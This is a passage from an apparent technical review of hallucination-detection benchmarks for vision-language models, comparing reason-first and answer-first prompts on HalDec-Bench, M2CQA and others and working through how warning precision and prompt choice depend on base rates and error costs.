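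Seth and colleagues offer more direct evidence from LLaVA-1.5, whose average attention per image patch stayed near zero while it answered HALLUCINOGEN's questions. But LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so even if half of all attention went to the image, the average patch would receive less than 0.1%. We would therefore expect an average near zero whether or not the model was using the image.

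CCHall is the main counterexample to the drift explanation, because the strongest models gained the most even though its prompt puts no limit on the reasoning. Drift also doesn't explain why AIN lost far more in Arabic than in English, unless drift is worse in Arabic.

### Limits of perception

When a model can't make out the relevant detail, no prompt will supply it, so changing the prompt should have little effect. This fits the small effects on HALLUCINOGEN's chest X-rays and PVFH-Bench's direct questions. It doesn't explain losses as large as AIN's, or the drop on questions that presuppose an object, because those models often rejected the same object when asked directly.

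LongHalQA's results by type of error suggest that it doesn't test perception, although it appears to. Detectors had particular trouble with numbers on HalDec-Bench, but on LongHalQA's multiple-choice questions, accuracy on invented objects and on wrong counts differed by less than 5 points for each of the six models with a breakdown. Qiu and colleagues describe object errors as relatively easy, but their figures give little support for this. On both types of error, three of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A strong tendency in those three to choose the option that says the text is right would hide any difference in how visible the errors are.

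### Weak command of the language

A model may read a language adequately but reason badly in it. In M2CQA's Arabic prompts, the instructions and the "thinking steps" label are in Arabic, so the models probably reasoned in Arabic. CCHall's instructions are in English, so a detector can translate a Welsh answer and then reason in English. This difference might explain why reasoning helped on CCHall but hurt some models on M2CQA, though both tests are multilingual.

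Translation quality makes the results harder to interpret. Mousi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the dialect translations and tested it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 15.8 for Egyptian and 13.8 for Levantine on standard test sets. These scores are low, but inconsistent spelling in the dialects can give even a good translation a low score.

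Gemma is again the exception, because its CFHR improved most in the dialects, where the language should have been hardest. Weak language skills also can't explain any of the losses on LongHalQA and HALLUCINOGEN, which are in English.

### Llama-4 against AIN and Fanar

The hardest results to reconcile are Llama-4's gains on HalDec-Bench and the losses of the two Arabic-focused models on M2CQA. Both experiments put reasoning before the verdict, and both include an answer-first baseline. Nearly everything else differs:

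| | Llama-4 on HalDec-Bench | AIN and Fanar on M2CQA |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | General-purpose, 109 billion parameters | Much smaller, with further training on Arabic |
| Language | English | English, Standard Arabic, two dialects |
| Images | MSCOCO and general web images | Web searches about 17 countries |
| Text | Sentences from VLM captions | Statements made from quiz options |
| False statements | Natural mistakes | Deliberately plausible alternatives |
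| Knowledge needed | Mostly what is visible | Often regional culture |
| Share of false statements | 8% to 27% in the VLM captions | 67% |
| Answer key | People | GPT-4.1, with people checking a sample |
| Verdict | Score from 0 to 100 | True or false |
| Length of reasoning | Two or three sentences | No limit |
| Unreadable output | Scores 50 | Counts as an error |
| Measure | AUROC | CFHR and two accuracies |

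The measure accounts for some of the contrast. With only two possible verdicts, AUROC is the average of the accuracies on true and false statements. On M2CQA it changes as follows, in percentage points, from the answer-first to the reason-first prompt:

| Detector | English | Standard Arabic | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Fanar-Oryx | −2 | −2 | −2 |
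| AIN | −6 | −22 | −20 |

Fanar's CFHR rose from 0.11 to 0.34 in Standard Arabic, but by this measure it lost only 2 points. The measure slightly understates the decline, because Fanar's threshold moved closer to neutral while its d′ fell by about half a point. Still, the large conflict with Llama-4 is mostly due to one model.

The differences in images, statements, answer key and scoring can't explain AIN's loss on their own, because they also applied to Gemma and Qwen3-VL, whose results hardly changed. Something about AIN must also contribute, and Arabic makes the loss worse. The most likely causes are unreadable output and poor reasoning in Arabic, possibly both, with AIN's small size contributing to each.

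The easiest first check would be to count AIN's unreadable answers. If there are few, the next step would be to have AIN reason in English about the same Arabic statements. If the loss shrank to about 6 points, as in English, that would suggest the language is responsible. Testing AIN on HalDec-Bench's captions would then show whether the remaining loss depends on the kind of statement M2CQA uses.

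### Why most warnings can be wrong

Outside a benchmark, the share of false statements decides what a detector's verdicts are worth. In HalDec-Bench, 6.5% of the sentences in GPT-5's captions are false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Out of 1,000 sentences:

- 65 are false, and the detector flags 58.5 of them.
- 935 are true, and the detector flags 93.5 of them.

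Only 58.5 of the 152 flags are right, or about 38%. In general, if π is the share of false sentences, h the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of true sentences it wrongly flags, the share of right flags is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The same detector's flags would be right 77% of the time for ShareGPT, where 26.6% of the sentences are false. For GPT-5's captions, a detector that catches 90% of errors would have to flag no more than about 6% of true sentences for at least half its flags to be right.

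Real detectors are much weaker than this one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best on GPT-5's captions, had an AUROC of 75.8% there, give or take about 4 points. If its evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, it could operate at settings like these:

| True sentences wrongly flagged | False sentences caught | Flags that are right | Errors among unflagged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 39% | 6.0% |
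| 10% | 39% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 61% | 90% | 9% | 1.8% |

The setting in the last row discards 63% of the sentences and cuts the error rate from 6.5% to 1.8%. It would be useless for warning a reader, but it might suit someone with far more captions than they need.

### Choosing a prompt for filtering

If the detector gives scores, a prompt's effect on the threshold hardly matters for filtering, because the user can keep the top fifth of sentences. The prompt should leave as few errors as possible in that fifth. AUROC measures this only roughly, because it also depends on how well the detector ranks the sentences that the filter will discard. Labeling a few hundred of the kept sentences under each prompt and comparing the error rates would be a better test. Reason-first prompts are worth testing here, particularly with several scores averaged.

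Saito and colleagues show that filtering captions can improve a model trained on those that remain. They generated 5 million captions with Qwen2, kept about 1 million that Qwen3-VL scored highly, and used them to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Given an MSCOCO caption, CLIP ranked the right image in its top five 58.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% when trained on randomly chosen captions. Top-five accuracy also rose on two of the other three retrieval tests and fell by 0.6 points on the third. They didn't compare filtering prompts, so it is unknown whether reasoning would justify the extra computation on 5 million captions.

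### Choosing a prompt for warnings

Most sentences that a user reads are true, so a small rise in false alarms can outweigh a larger rise in caught errors. Here are four sets of M2CQA rates applied to text in which 6.5% of the statements are false:

| Detector and prompt | CFHR | False statements caught | True statements wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Standard Arabic, direct | 0.30 | 81% | 7% | 45% |
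| Gemma, Standard Arabic, reason-first | 0.23 | 86% | 10% | 37% |
| AIN, dialects, direct | 0.79 | 38% | 3% | 47% |
| AIN, dialects, answer-first | 0.43 | 72% | 9% | 36% |

For both models, the prompt with the better CFHR would give the less reliable warnings. That doesn't make it the wrong prompt, because it also catches more errors. The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Gemma's reason-first prompt is better than its direct prompt only if

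0.065 × 0.05 × (cost of a missed error) > 0.935 × 0.03 × (cost of a false alarm),

which means that a missed error must be about nine times as costly as a false alarm. That could well be true for a description of a medicine label, but probably not for a holiday photograph.

False warnings also add up over a caption. GPT-5's captions average 4.5 sentences. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of true sentences and its mistakes are independent, about 38% of fully correct captions of that length would get at least one false warning.

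A second check on the flagged sentences would help. If another detector had the same 90% and 10% rates and made independent mistakes, 85% of the sentences flagged by both would be false, and these would include 81% of all the errors. Detectors share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. It would probably be smallest when a model reviews its own flags, since a review can overturn correct verdicts as well as fix wrong ones. But only about 15% of sentences would need the second check, so using a slower prompt or a different model for it would be practical.
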